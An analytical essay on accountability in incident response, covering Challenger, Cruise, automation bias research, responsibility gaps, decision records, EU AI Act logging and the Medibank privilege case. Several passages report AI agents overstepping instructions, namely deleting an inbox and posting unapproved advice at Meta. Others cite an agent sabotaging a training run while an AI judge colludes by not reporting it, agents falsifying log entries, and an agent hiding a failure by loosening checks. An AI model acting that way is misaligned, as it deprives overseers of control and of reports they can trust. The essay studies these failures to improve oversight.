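Neither Challenger nor Cruise shows a top executive deliberately avoiding the facts. Aldrich wasn't told because managers below him thought they had settled the matter, and the commission was troubled by a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. Subordinates have their own reasons to hold back bad news, since it can delay their project and invites questions about why they didn't deal with the problem themselves. Outsiders can't easily tell an executive who avoids bad news from one whose staff withhold it.

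The most direct remedy is to raise *s* by judging executives on what a competent person in their job would have found out. Quinn Emanuel did this with Vogt. After the DMV suspended the permits, he complained in a message that he remembered "getting inconsistent reports as to what was shared" with regulators. The firm treated this as evidence of poor leadership rather than an excuse. Some officers also have a legal duty to report serious problems upward, which makes it riskier for subordinates to shield their superiors.

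Lowering *C* also helps. An executive who can order a one-day pause without explaining it to investors has less to fear from the answers to their questions. The company should also keep each briefing as the executive received it, along with any questions they sent back. These records would show whether an executive received a long run of alarming briefings and asked no questions, which would be hard to explain.

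### Decisions to leave alone

An executive who is anxious not to seem uninformed may get too involved in details. Just after one in the morning on October 3, Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, did a video editor's job, cutting a four-second video of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Interviewees also recalled him insisting on approving everything that went to the media. Yet a week later, a decision that belonged near the top of the company was made by a paralegal, who concluded without any review that NHTSA needed no new information about the worst accident in Cruise's history.

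Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had anticipated this danger. On the afternoon before the launch, he asked colleagues to make sure that engineers rather than programme managers decided the temperature limit.

A workable division has specialists decide what the evidence shows and executives decide how much of the remaining risk the organization will accept. For example, engineers would determine whether cold slows down a seal, or whether a car can detect a person underneath it. Executives would decide whether to fly anyway, or whether to tell the public. They can reject the specialists' advice, but they shouldn't rewrite the finding to match their decision. The division isn't always this clear, because "safe enough" combines a finding with a judgement about risk, and specialists and executives may each have to write down separately what they mean by it.

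Stopping a system is an exception, because it often can't wait for an executive. At Cruise, the question of grounding the fleet reached senior leaders about 15 hours after the crash. A safety lead with the authority to stop the fleet could have grounded the cars overnight. Vogt and West could then have decided whether to put the cars back on the road once they had the engineers' analysis.

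## AI systems as participants in the chain of judgment

People made the disputed decisions at Thiokol and Cruise, so investigators could at least ask them why. Companies now give AI systems some of the work of incident response, which might include sorting alerts, summarising evidence for the next person, recommending what to do, or making changes to other systems.

| What the AI system does | Human decision it replaces or shapes | How that decision can lose its owner |
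|---|---|---|
| Makes changes, such as revoking a credential | Whether to make this change now | Whoever gave it access never considered this particular change |
| Sorts alerts | Whether anyone needs to look | Nobody sees the alerts it closes |
| Summarises for the next person | Which facts and doubts to pass on | Whoever sends the summary did not choose what to leave out |
| Recommends a decision | What to do | The approver trusts the system, and its developers trust the approver to check |

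When an AI system can make changes itself, the human decision is the earlier one to give it access. An engineer who lets an agent restart services has approved restarts in general. If the agent later restarts a server and wipes evidence, no person decided on that restart, so a reviewer has to trace the decision to grant access and any conditions attached to it. An agent may also violate those conditions. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told an agent to confirm with her before acting, but TechCrunch reports that it deleted her entire inbox.

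Decisions about alerts are even harder to trace. The closest thing to a human decision may be the choice of how confident the system must be before it closes an alert. Reviewers can check a sample of closed alerts, but they need a large sample to find rare mistakes. If one in 1,000 closed alerts involves a serious problem, a reviewer has to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Focusing on alerts that the system nearly escalated would be quicker, but it would miss the mistakes the system made with high confidence.

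### The advice nobody approved

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows how it can become unclear who is responsible for a decision, even when the AI system only gives advice. Jyoti Mann (2026) reported the incident in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, drawing on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

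A second employee followed the incorrect advice. For nearly two hours, employees without authorization could access sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. TechCrunch identifies this employee as the person who had asked the question. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

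Meta's spokesperson blamed human error in a statement to The Verge, which Futurism quotes. The spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that they were dealing with a bot. The spokesperson also said the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

This is probably true, but it explains only one step. Before that step, somebody had set up or permitted a tool that could post to the forum without its user's consent. The engineer who ran it asked for an analysis and never decided to publish one. After the post appeared, one employee was able to expose a large amount of data for nearly two hours. The published accounts don't identify who was responsible for the agent's permissions or for the controls on the data.

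Posting the answer was also an action, and the engineer had not approved it. If the agent had asked first, the engineer could have read the advice and perhaps caught the mistake. The disclaimer doesn't replace that check. It told readers that a machine had written the answer, but Meta has not said whether it told them that no person had reviewed it. On a forum where colleagues use agents to help with replies, a reader could reasonably assume that the engineer had read the answer before it was posted.

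The exposure can be traced to an employee who made a change, but no one can be identified as having decided to publish the advice. Several headlines called the agent "rogue", which is no better than blaming the employee, because both draw attention away from whoever let the agent post. Even if the agent had asked for approval, the engineer might have approved the advice without reading it closely.

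### Why people follow bad advice

People often follow a machine even when they have better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this tendency, known as automation bias, as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Automation bias produces omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other evidence, or despite that evidence.

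In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her team had 80 students carry out simulated flight tasks. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one followed none, although the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and their gauges were always right.

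Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others, so a company could have good reason to use such a tool despite the errors it causes. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they followed its wrong instructions anyway. This makes it doubtful that a disclaimer like Meta's would do much.

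Making people answer for their decisions seems to work better. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick again used simulated flight tasks with an imperfect aid, but told some participants that they would have to account for particular parts of their performance. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than those who did not.

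What responders are held accountable for may affect how carefully they check an AI system's work. OpenAI's half-hour limits after an alert make responders accountable for speed. A responder could meet those limits by accepting an AI system's classification without reading the evidence, so the company would also have to ask how the responder checked the classification.

A later experiment also supports this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

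The evidence is limited, though. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only these two studies of accountability in people supervising automation. He notes that a researcher was present as an authority figure in both, which may have made participants more careful than they would be alone at night. In his own experiment, 40 people played a simulation without an authority figure present. Those who expected an interview afterwards still behaved differently, but he calls the result inconclusive.

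Wilkins also cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability usually helped most when people knew about it before deciding and did not know what their audience thought. A company can easily meet the first condition by telling responders in advance that a reviewer will ask how they checked any AI advice. The second is harder because staff usually know whether their managers want a run to continue.

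### Chatbots and confident answers

Skitka's aid gave short instructions, but a language model can also argue fluently for a wrong answer. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call accepting an AI system's answer in place of one's own reasoning "cognitive surrender". They gave participants problems designed to test whether people will override their first intuition. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

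In a third experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Most incident responders would not get immediate feedback. Someone who wrongly closes an alert may not find out for weeks, if ever.

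Another study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), used a model that usually got the test questions wrong, so that trusting it could not count as sensible delegation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the figures:

| Condition | Willingness to admit ignorance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44% | 27% |
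| AI advice | 3% | 9% |
| AI advice, with payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% |

The first column may matter more in an incident than the second. When an operator says "I don't know what this scanning is," the incident lead has a reason to investigate, but a plausible explanation repeated from a chatbot gives the lead a reason to stop. The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a company would presumably not choose a model that was usually wrong. But even a good model will get some unfamiliar incidents wrong, and those are the cases when responders most need to admit that they don't know.

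Payment in these experiments gave people a consequence for being right or wrong, but nobody asked for their reasons, so the results don't show that accountability no longer works. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, by contrast, made people expect to explain themselves. In a closer test, responders would have to justify their use of a chatbot's advice to a reviewer whose opinion they didn't know.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had simulated the product and made it wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms after a run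 of ten correct suggestions, so the figures are not estimates of accuracy in hospitals. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also found automation bias among physicians using a language model.

These results weaken the usual assurance that a human approves every AI recommendation. Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong action 5% of the time. If the approver rejects 20% of those mistakes, as people did in Shaw and Nave's experiment without the bonus and feedback, the wrong action goes ahead in 4% of cases. If the approver rejects 42%, as people did with the bonus and feedback, it goes ahead in 2.9%. Incident responders may do better than people solving puzzles for small payments, but a company can find out only by planting known mistakes in exercises and counting how many its staff catch.

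### Summaries that sound too sure

A human approver may also rely on a summary that an AI system wrote. An incident lead can ask an operator who wrote a summary what they left out and why, but an operator who forwards a language model's summary may not know that anything is missing. In that case, the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described happens without anyone having weighed the evidence.

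Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested a version of this problem in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts being summarised, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. For example, a paper might report that a treatment helped the patients in one trial, and the summary might claim that it helps patients in general. The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

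Telling the models to be accurate did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, which suggests the next release may not fix it. But companies have since replaced most of those models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the systems responders use in late 2026.

Incident notes are also shorter and messier than scientific papers, and they go out of date within hours. Still, it is easy to imagine the same kind of error. An operator might write, "We found no sign of an outside intruder in the logs we checked," and the summary might read, "There is no outside intruder." The summary leaves out that the search covered only certain logs, and it turns one afternoon's result into a standing fact, even though it sounds more useful than the original.

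A company could test this with its own closed incidents. Reviewers would first list the important doubts in the original notes. A language model and an experienced engineer would then each write a handoff message from those notes, and the reviewers would count how many of the doubts each message kept. The test needs the engineer because people also drop caveats, as people at NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. If the model kept more doubts than the engineer, the company should probably use the model.

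The person who sends a summary needs to take responsibility for it. An operator who can't read every log can still open the ones behind the main conclusion and state the biggest doubt in their own words. A reviewer could then fairly ask the operator about its contents, which would be pointless if the operator had only pressed "send".

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can be held responsible in these situations. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the classic case that sometimes no one can. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. A machine that learns after leaving its makers may follow rules that neither the makers nor the user can predict, so Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be blamed when it causes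 harm.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into several parts in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each looks different in an incident:

- A culpability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody is fairly to blame. An AI system might miss a new kind of attack despite thorough testing.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own part in what happened. An operator might have no idea why the system that they rely on closed an alert.
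- A public accountability gap exists when officials can't explain a decision to the public or its representatives, for example because an agency used a system that nobody there understands.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm. Each team may assume that another one checks what an agent can access.

The fourth gap opens before any harm occurs. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids could weaken a user's sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. Even if nobody deceives the user, approving a system's recommendations can come to feel like clicking through a form after the system has been right for months.

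Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and trying to change future conduct. Even when it is hard to find one person to blame, people can still ask developers and users to explain themselves, and they can correct or restrict the machine.

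Tigard is more persuasive about the cases that have reached the public so far. Matthias's argument depends on how unpredictable the machine's behaviour was, but a forum can often ask about something more predictable. People at Meta could ask whether the agent was able to post without permission, even if they didn't foresee its wrong advice. Similarly, anyone can ask who restarted OpenAI's evaluations in July without predicting an agent's every step. If outsiders can't find out, it is because they lack information about human decisions, not because of the nature of machine learning.

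Matthias's argument is stronger when a company has tested a system well, limited its access and watched it closely, and the system still does something nobody could reasonably have expected. There may then be no one to blame. But this culpability gap is much easier to accept when someone at the company can still account for its precautions to a regulator.

### The nearest human

An organization can also close the gap in responsibility unfairly, by blaming whoever happened to be closest to the incident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of a technological system they had little control over.

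One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France 447. The copilots made mistakes, but automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. People are tempted to blame the last person in control because that person's mistake is usually the easiest to see. The decisions that put them in that position may have taken years and involved hundreds of people.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) notes that the automated system failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake, but the criminal case ended five years later when the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

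The driver deserved some of the blame. Federal crash investigators found that she had been looking at her phone when her job was to watch the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about the complacency that automation tends to cause. Skitka's experiments suggest that such complacency is a predictable result of giving someone a mostly reliable system to monitor. Because most people do this kind of monitoring badly, a full account of responsibility also has to include the people who designed the driver's job.

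Meta's case only partly fits Elish's concept. The employee who followed the advice had control over the change, unlike someone trying to take over from a machine at the last second. But Meta's spokesperson publicly faulted that employee without mentioning whoever set the agent's permissions. Nothing in the published reports suggests that Meta disciplined the employee, so the blame may have been limited to one sentence in a press statement.

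A company can unintentionally create a crumple zone by adding human approval to a fast system. A reviewer who has to approve 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each if they take no breaks. When one goes wrong, the log will record that the reviewer approved it. Investigators should ask how many recommendations the reviewer had rejected that month, and what happened after those rejections. If the reviewer had rejected none, the approval may never have been a real decision.

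### Restraint before the act

The prospect of consequences can influence how a person acts. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that this influence is missing when an organization delegates to an AI agent. A human operator knows they may lose their job or authority over a bad decision, but an AI agent has no career to protect. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but DeBardeleben sees these as repairs to a component rather than consequences for the agent.

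His main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The quickest way to finish the run may be to loosen a tolerance or remove a diagnostic, which would hide the cause of the failure. A scientist might be tempted to do the same but would know that a colleague could find out. If the agent's deployment rewards finishing the run, the agent may predict that the change will hide an error and still make the change.

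One objection is that society regulates an autopilot's manufacturer and operator rather than holding the autopilot accountable, and could treat AI agents the same way. DeBardeleben accepts most of this but argues that liability can influence an agent's action only through what the organization does beforehand. Unless the threat of a lawsuit leads somebody to narrow the agent's permissions or require approval for risky changes, liability takes effect only after the damage.

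Another reply is to build AI systems that care about their own future. DeBardeleben doubts that this would be safer, since a system that feared losing its authority might conceal mistakes or resist shutdown. People can behave similarly, but organizations usually have more experience catching them.

The strength of the argument depends on how much accountability restrains people. The experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick is modest evidence that it does, because participants made fewer mistakes when they expected to explain themselves. Accountability can also fail, as it did at Cruise, where executives who could expect questions from regulators still left out the dragging. And an agent can show some restraint without any personal stake, as one did when it hesitated during the Hugging Face intrusion. DeBardeleben agrees that training can improve behaviour but thinks it can't replace an institution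 that reviews how someone uses authority.

DeBardeleben wants organizations to separate proposing an action from approving it. In incident response, the AI system that wrote an alert's summary should not be the only one to recommend closing the alert, because an omission in the summary would carry over into the recommendation. Using a second model helps only if it has different information or a different task. He cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

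A human approver can have the same weakness if everything they know about the incident comes from the system asking for approval. They need a way to check the evidence without relying on that system, such as reading the original logs or calling the engineer who saw the alert. At Meta, the second employee could have asked the engineer whose agent posted the answer whether anyone had checked it.

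## Recording who decided what, and why

While people still remember what they did, an investigator can find out by calling the engineer. Months later, a regulator has to rely mostly on what people and machines recorded at the time. An incident can leave thousands of records, but few explain a decision.

Most entries in an incident record are system logs, which software writes as it runs. A log can show which account signed in, when a service stopped and which tools an agent used. Communications such as e-mails, chat messages and calls show what people told each other. Decision records are the only entries that people write specifically to explain a choice.

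Decisions are hard to reconstruct from logs. If an executive orders a restart and an engineer carries it out, the log will contain the engineer's account name. A decision to leave a system running may not appear at all. Chat messages contain more of the reasoning, but people argue for several options at once and then decide on a call. Cruise's incident channel had 77 members, and a message like "fine, go ahead" in a channel that size would not show who had agreed to what. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR argued a thorough investigation would need interviews with staff as well as complete transcripts.

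An AI agent's logs often include the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning can't explain why a person let the agent run. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose keeping an agent's activity log alongside a decision journal that also includes human approvals and overrides. They have not tested the idea, but they illustrate it with a sample log from an agent that drafts e-mails. In the log, the agent is waiting for approval from the person who started the task. An approval logged this way would show that the person agreed, but the company would have to ask separately for the reason.

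### A worked example

Suppose a bus company uses an AI agent to pay refunds and to tell passengers about cancellations. One snowy Saturday, the agent starts sending cancellation notices for some buses that are running. About one notice in ten is false, which is hard to spot among so many real cancellations. The incident lead has stop authority, but only the chief operating officer may approve a restart. Three people write these records:

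| | Carol Denny, operator | Imran Sethi, incident lead | Joan Firth, chief operating officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 9:25 a.m. Leave the agent running. | 11:20 a.m. Pause the agent. | 2:40 p.m. Restart the agent, with staff approving every notice. This overrides Sethi's advice. |
| Held since | 8:00, start of shift | 11:05, took command from Denny | 2:10, when Sethi referred the restart to me. He keeps command of the response. |
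| Evidence | One passenger got a notice for a bus that is running. I checked ten other notices and all were right. | Five complaints. Six of the 50 notices I checked were false. | Sethi's record. 1,900 refund requests are waiting. An engineer suspects a timetable file but hasn't confirmed it. |
| Reasons | It looks like a one-off, and a pause would delay refunds for stranded passengers. | A false notice can make someone miss a trip. We can pay late refunds on Monday. | Passengers need the money to rebook today. Staff can catch false notices. |
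| Doubts and objections | I haven't asked whether anything changed overnight. | We don't know the cause. The agent may also be deleting bookings. | Sethi wants the agent off until we know the cause. |
| Passed on | Nothing. I'll look again at 11:00 or after a second complaint. | To Firth: this record and my advice to keep the agent off. | To Sethi: restart now and report to me at 6:00. |

It later turns out that the agent had been deleting bookings and deleted another 40 between the restart and six o'clock. A year later, a regulator applies the five-question test.

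The records show who was responsible for each decision and from when. Denny was in charge until 11:05, so she has to explain the notices that went out before then. Sethi has to explain the 15 minutes between taking command and pausing the agent, and Firth has to explain the restart. With only the system log, the regulator would see Sethi's account pausing the agent at 11:20 and restarting it at 2:40, so he would appear to have decided on the restart, which he had argued against. The log would have no entry for Denny's decision at 9:25.

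The regulator can also judge what Denny knew and why she let the agent continue. Her check was weak, because even if one notice in ten is false, a random sample of ten has about a 35% chance of containing no false ones. But she did check and set a time to look again, so it would be unfair to accuse her of ignoring the complaint.

The answer to the last question, about what each person passed on, is the most useful here. Sethi told Firth that the agent might be deleting bookings, a problem that having staff approve the notices would not have prevented. Firth's record doesn't mention this possibility, so the regulator knows where it was left out and whom to ask about it. Somebody still has to interview Firth, because the records can't show whether she missed Sethi's warning or read it and thought it unlikely.

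If Denny's record left out the evidence, the regulator would still know that she left the agent running because the error looked like a one-off, but not what she knew at the time. She might have had one complaint or 20, and she might have checked ten notices or none. The regulator could learn from the log that the agent had sent 30 false notices by 9:25, but not whether she had seen any of them. The regulator also couldn't assess her reason, because its strength depends on how carefully she had checked. Denny would have the most to lose, since she would have only her memory to prove that she had checked.

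A company doesn't need such a record for every choice. It most needs one for decisions to close an alert, keep a system running after a warning, reject a specialist's advice, or restart. The record of Denny's decision is the easiest to skip, because at 9:25 nobody had declared an incident and she had no form in front of her.

### Logs that are missing or wrong

The regulator would still want the bus company's logs, to confirm that Denny's ten notices were correct. Companies often discover at this point that they don't have the logs they thought they had. Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes this in *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, a Help Net Security interview about incidents in which employees use AI tools without permission. She has often asked for logs and waited three days to hear that the company can't find them or never stored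 them. Some companies wrongly believed they were recording certain events.

Systems overwrite old entries to save space, so even a working log starts to disappear as soon as an incident happens. Wityak thinks firewall records of connections to outside AI services are likely to go first, and they are often the best evidence of what data left the company. She is speaking from experience and gives no failure rates, and her employer sells help with incidents. But a company can easily check her point by asking staff to reconstruct one agent's actions on an ordinary day three months ago.

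The entries that survive may also lack timestamps. OpenAI's transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation had none for individual actions, according to *The agents used better integrity primitives than their...*, a post on the forum LessWrong. METR devised a way to estimate the times and checked it against 20 timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. Without reliable times, a reviewer can't always tell whether an agent acted before or after a person decided to let it continue.

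AI agents may also be able to alter the logs. Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident* reports that roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, all small in scale. A company can guard against this by copying each entry, as the software writes it, to storage the agent can't change. Readers then need to know which copy of the log they are reading.

### What EU law requires

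The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Under the Act's *Article 12* (European Commission), these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working.

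Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs, where they control them, for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Providers are the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organizations that use the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same six-month minimum.

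None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the Act. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

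Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for people who have to ask a court for evidence. Customers of the Australian health insurer Medibank, for example, applied for its investigation reports in December 2023, about 14 months after the company discovered a data breach. If Medibank had kept its logs for only six months, they would have been gone by then. A company that expects a lawsuit usually has to preserve evidence for longer, but it may delete the logs before it expects one.

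The bigger limitation is that the Act's logging duties are about what a system did. Article 12 mentions the people involved only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For these systems, the log must identify whoever verified a result, but it does not have to record why they accepted it.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often produce an organization chart and think this is enough. It says they need a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This would bring a company much closer to a decision record, but it is advice on proving compliance, and the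 Act's logging articles don't specify it.

The Act would probably not have helped in either case above. The bus company's refund agent doesn't obviously belong to any high-risk category, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, which is probably how OpenAI would describe its evaluations.

### Reasons written afterwards

People who write a decision record after an incident already know how it ended, and this changes what they think they knew at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, participants read about a 19th-century conflict between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those who were first told that a particular outcome had occurred tended to rate it as more likely than participants who weren't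 told the result. The effect persisted when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not known the outcome.

Hindsight bias can affect both the person who writes a late record and the person who reads it. If Denny wrote hers on Monday, she might remember the first complaint as more worrying than it seemed on Saturday. She might sincerely remember checking 20 notices when she had checked ten. A reviewer who knows about the deleted bookings would find it hard to believe that one false notice ever looked like a one-off.

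Late entries are better than none, as long as they show when they were written and leave the earlier entries intact. On Monday, Denny could add that she now recalls a second phone call, and a reviewer could decide how much weight to give that memory. But if she edited her Saturday entry to include the call, nobody could tell that she had remembered it later.

To reduce hindsight bias in its review, a company could also give Denny's record to a few operators from another team, without telling them what happened next, and ask what they would have done at 9:25. If most of them would also have left the agent running, the company should look at its escalation rules before it criticises Denny. This takes perhaps ten minutes per operator. It works only if somebody recorded, before the outcome was clear, what Denny knew.

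### When lawyers commission the investigation

Investigators may write a full account that outsiders never see. Legal privilege lets clients keep certain communications with their lawyers confidential, even from a court, so that they can ask for advice frankly. It can also cover a report by an outside expert. In Australia, a company claiming privilege over a document has to show that the document's dominant purpose was legal advice or litigation.

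In 2022, criminals used stolen credentials to enter Medibank's systems and take customer data. Customers brought a class action and asked the Federal Court of Australia to make the company hand over seven technical reports and some messages about the ransom demand. The judge, Rofe (2025), in *McClure v Medibank Private Limited*, went through the documents' purposes one by one. The result, which Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025) also summarises, was as follows:

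| Documents | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports by CrowdStrike, a security company | Yes | Medibank's lawyers requested them so that they could understand what the criminals had done and advise the company. |
| Two reports by Threat Intelligence, another security company | Yes | The lawyers needed technical help to advise on an investigation by the privacy regulator. |
| Communications with CyberCX and Coveware | Yes | They supported legal advice, including on whether paying a ransom would be lawful. |
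| Three reports by Deloitte, a consulting firm | No | Medibank commissioned them for several purposes, and legal advice did not dominate. |

The Deloitte reports covered the incident, the response, the root cause, and whether Medibank had met a financial regulator's security standard. An outsider would probably want to read these documents most. Medibank had told the stock exchange that it was commissioning an external review to learn from the event and protect its customers, and that it would share the key outcomes "where appropriate". It also consulted the financial regulator on the review's scope, hoping to avoid a second review.

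Medibank's chair and chief executive both testified that the main purpose had been to get legal advice. Rofe accepted that they believed this but gave more weight to what the company had written and done at the time. The chair also conceded that he had never intended to make the results public, despite the company's repeated promises to share them.

Labelling the work as legal support made little difference. CrowdStrike's first contract, signed on the day it was called in, described the work as support for legal advice. Rofe found that the work's real purpose was to stop the attack and find out what the criminals had taken. She chose not to read the disputed documents, partly because she expected them to be full of privilege wording that would prove very little.

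Privilege did not depend on a report's subject either. In December 2022, Threat Intelligence gave Medibank a report with a detailed timeline of the incident, and Medibank did not claim privilege over it. A month later, the same firm produced a report with almost the same title for Medibank's lawyers, and that one was privileged. Claimants can't read CrowdStrike's analysis for the lawyers, but privilege in that analysis does not extend to the earlier, unprotected information it drew on.

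In *Medibank Private Limited v McClure*, Wigney, Lee and Hespe (2026) refused the company permission to appeal. They thought Rofe had been wrong about whether Medibank's public statements would have waived part of any privilege it had, but this did not change the result. Medibank says in *2022 cybercrime event* that the court ordered it to give the Deloitte reports to the claimants under a confidentiality regime, so the public still can't read them. By then, nearly three and a half years had passed since the company discovered the breach.

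On this reasoning, the bus company could not make Denny's record confidential by copying in a lawyer, because she wrote it to help run the response. But if nobody had written anything that Saturday, and the company's lawyers had interviewed Denny, Sethi and Firth a month later to prepare for a lawsuit, privilege might cover the only written account of their reasons. Passengers who sued could still question all three, but would have to rely on memories affected by a month of hindsight.

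Other countries apply different tests, and companies can disclose a lawyer's report, as Cruise did. But a company that wants its decisions to stay traceable should keep its records of them separate from the legal investigation.

Some lawyers will worry that this creates evidence against their client, and Wityak agrees in the Help Net Security interview that it can. She has seen companies write down that a control was necessary and then never introduce it, which harmed their position with regulators and insurers. She advises companies to write more carefully rather than write less. If a company decides to leave a risk alone for now, she recommends recording why, what protection it has in the meantime, and when it will look again. Denny's record includes two of these, the reason and the time to look again.

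### Names and blame

Denny may still be reluctant to put her name to a decision that could cost her job. Many technology companies try to prevent this fear by holding blameless reviews, where people look for the conditions that led to a failure without accusing individuals. Google's engineers recommend these reviews in *Site Reliability Engineering*, arguing that people who expect punishment will hide what they did, so the company will never learn the cause and will repeat the mistake.

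A decision record seems to conflict with this, because it has to identify who decided. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker offers one way to resolve the conflict in *Just Culture* (2007). Under most versions of just culture, organizations are supposed to forgive honest mistakes and punish recklessness. Dekker thinks the difficult part is deciding who gets to judge which is which. The same act can look like a mistake to a colleague and negligence to a prosecutor, especially after somebody has been hurt.

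In later editions, Dekker favours a restorative approach, which begins by asking who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet that need. Denny would still have to explain her decision, perhaps to a passenger who missed a funeral because of a false notice, and help put things right. Of the elements in Bovens's definition of accountability, Dekker keeps the explanation and the questioning but replaces most punishment with repair. He therefore accepts knowing who made a decision, but objects to what organizations usually do with that knowledge.

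His critics think some conduct deserves a penalty. James Reason, the psychologist who popularised the idea of just culture, held that people need to know where the line lies between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued that hospitals had taken the no-blame approach too far. They wanted penalties for doctors who repeatedly ignored an established safety rule, such as washing their hands, once the hospital had made the rule easy to follow.

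That criticism applies better to an operator who repeatedly closes alerts without opening them, like a doctor who won't wash their hands, than to Denny, who faced an unfamiliar problem with little information. Dekker's approach also has a weakness when the people harmed are outside the company. If the bus company runs the restorative process itself, it decides how much repair its own conduct requires, and passengers may reasonably prefer a court.

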